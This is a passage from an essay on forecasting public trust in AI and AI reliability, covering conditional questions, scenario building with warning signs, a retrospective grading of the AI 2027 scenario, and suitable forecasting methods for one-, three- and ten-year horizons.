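Alexander suggests adding the other causes to the question, so that the forecaster compares an accident with no accident while model quality, news coverage and other factors stay the same. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast. A machine could forecast them all at some expense, but its answers might not be accurate. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts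 Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

### When no probability can be defended

Giving a probability that a particular share of people will trust AI's information in 2036 would be false precision. By then, people may not know when they are using AI, and "AI" may mean something else to them. It is more honest to give scenarios, provided that each comes with a sign that would show it is happening.

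In one scenario, people stop noticing AI because it is built into other products. A growing number would then say they never use AI while their device records show that they do. In another, belief in AI's accuracy comes to depend on party loyalty. Quinnipiac's polling doesn't show this yet. In 2026, 19% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats trusted AI's information at least most of the time. A ten-point difference between the parties would be a clear warning.

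Scenarios with numbers and dates can be graded afterwards. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped to write. Measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. So people can expect too much of AI, even when most expected too little.

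Detail makes a scenario feel more likely, even though each added development lowers the chance that all of it will happen. A scenario that needs five independent developments, each with a 70% chance, has only about a 17% chance of coming true.

### Choosing a method by horizon

With the assumptions used for the Quinnipiac question, the 95% range around 21% is about ±6 points after one year, ±9 after three and ±15 after ten. The choice of method should change along with it:

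| Horizon | Trust | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One year | No change, with a small adjustment by a panel, a market or an AI forecaster | The recent trend on a fixed test |
| Three years | No change with a wider range, plus conditional forecasts for accidents and elections | Expert forecasts, leaning towards faster progress |
| Ten years | A reference class that includes failures, plus scenarios | Scenarios |

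A forecaster can score a one-year forecast and learn from the result, and the Metaculus tests are some evidence that a good panel or AI system will help. For a three-year forecast, she should trust experts' numbers less, given how the AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament turned out. She can still settle the question at three years, and she should revise her forecast after each new poll.

The ±15-point range at ten years assumes that the pollster will still be asking the same question and that people will still understand it the same way. Regulators, insurers and other forecasters who need to plan that far ahead would do better to prepare for both overtrust and undertrust than to rely on a single figure.
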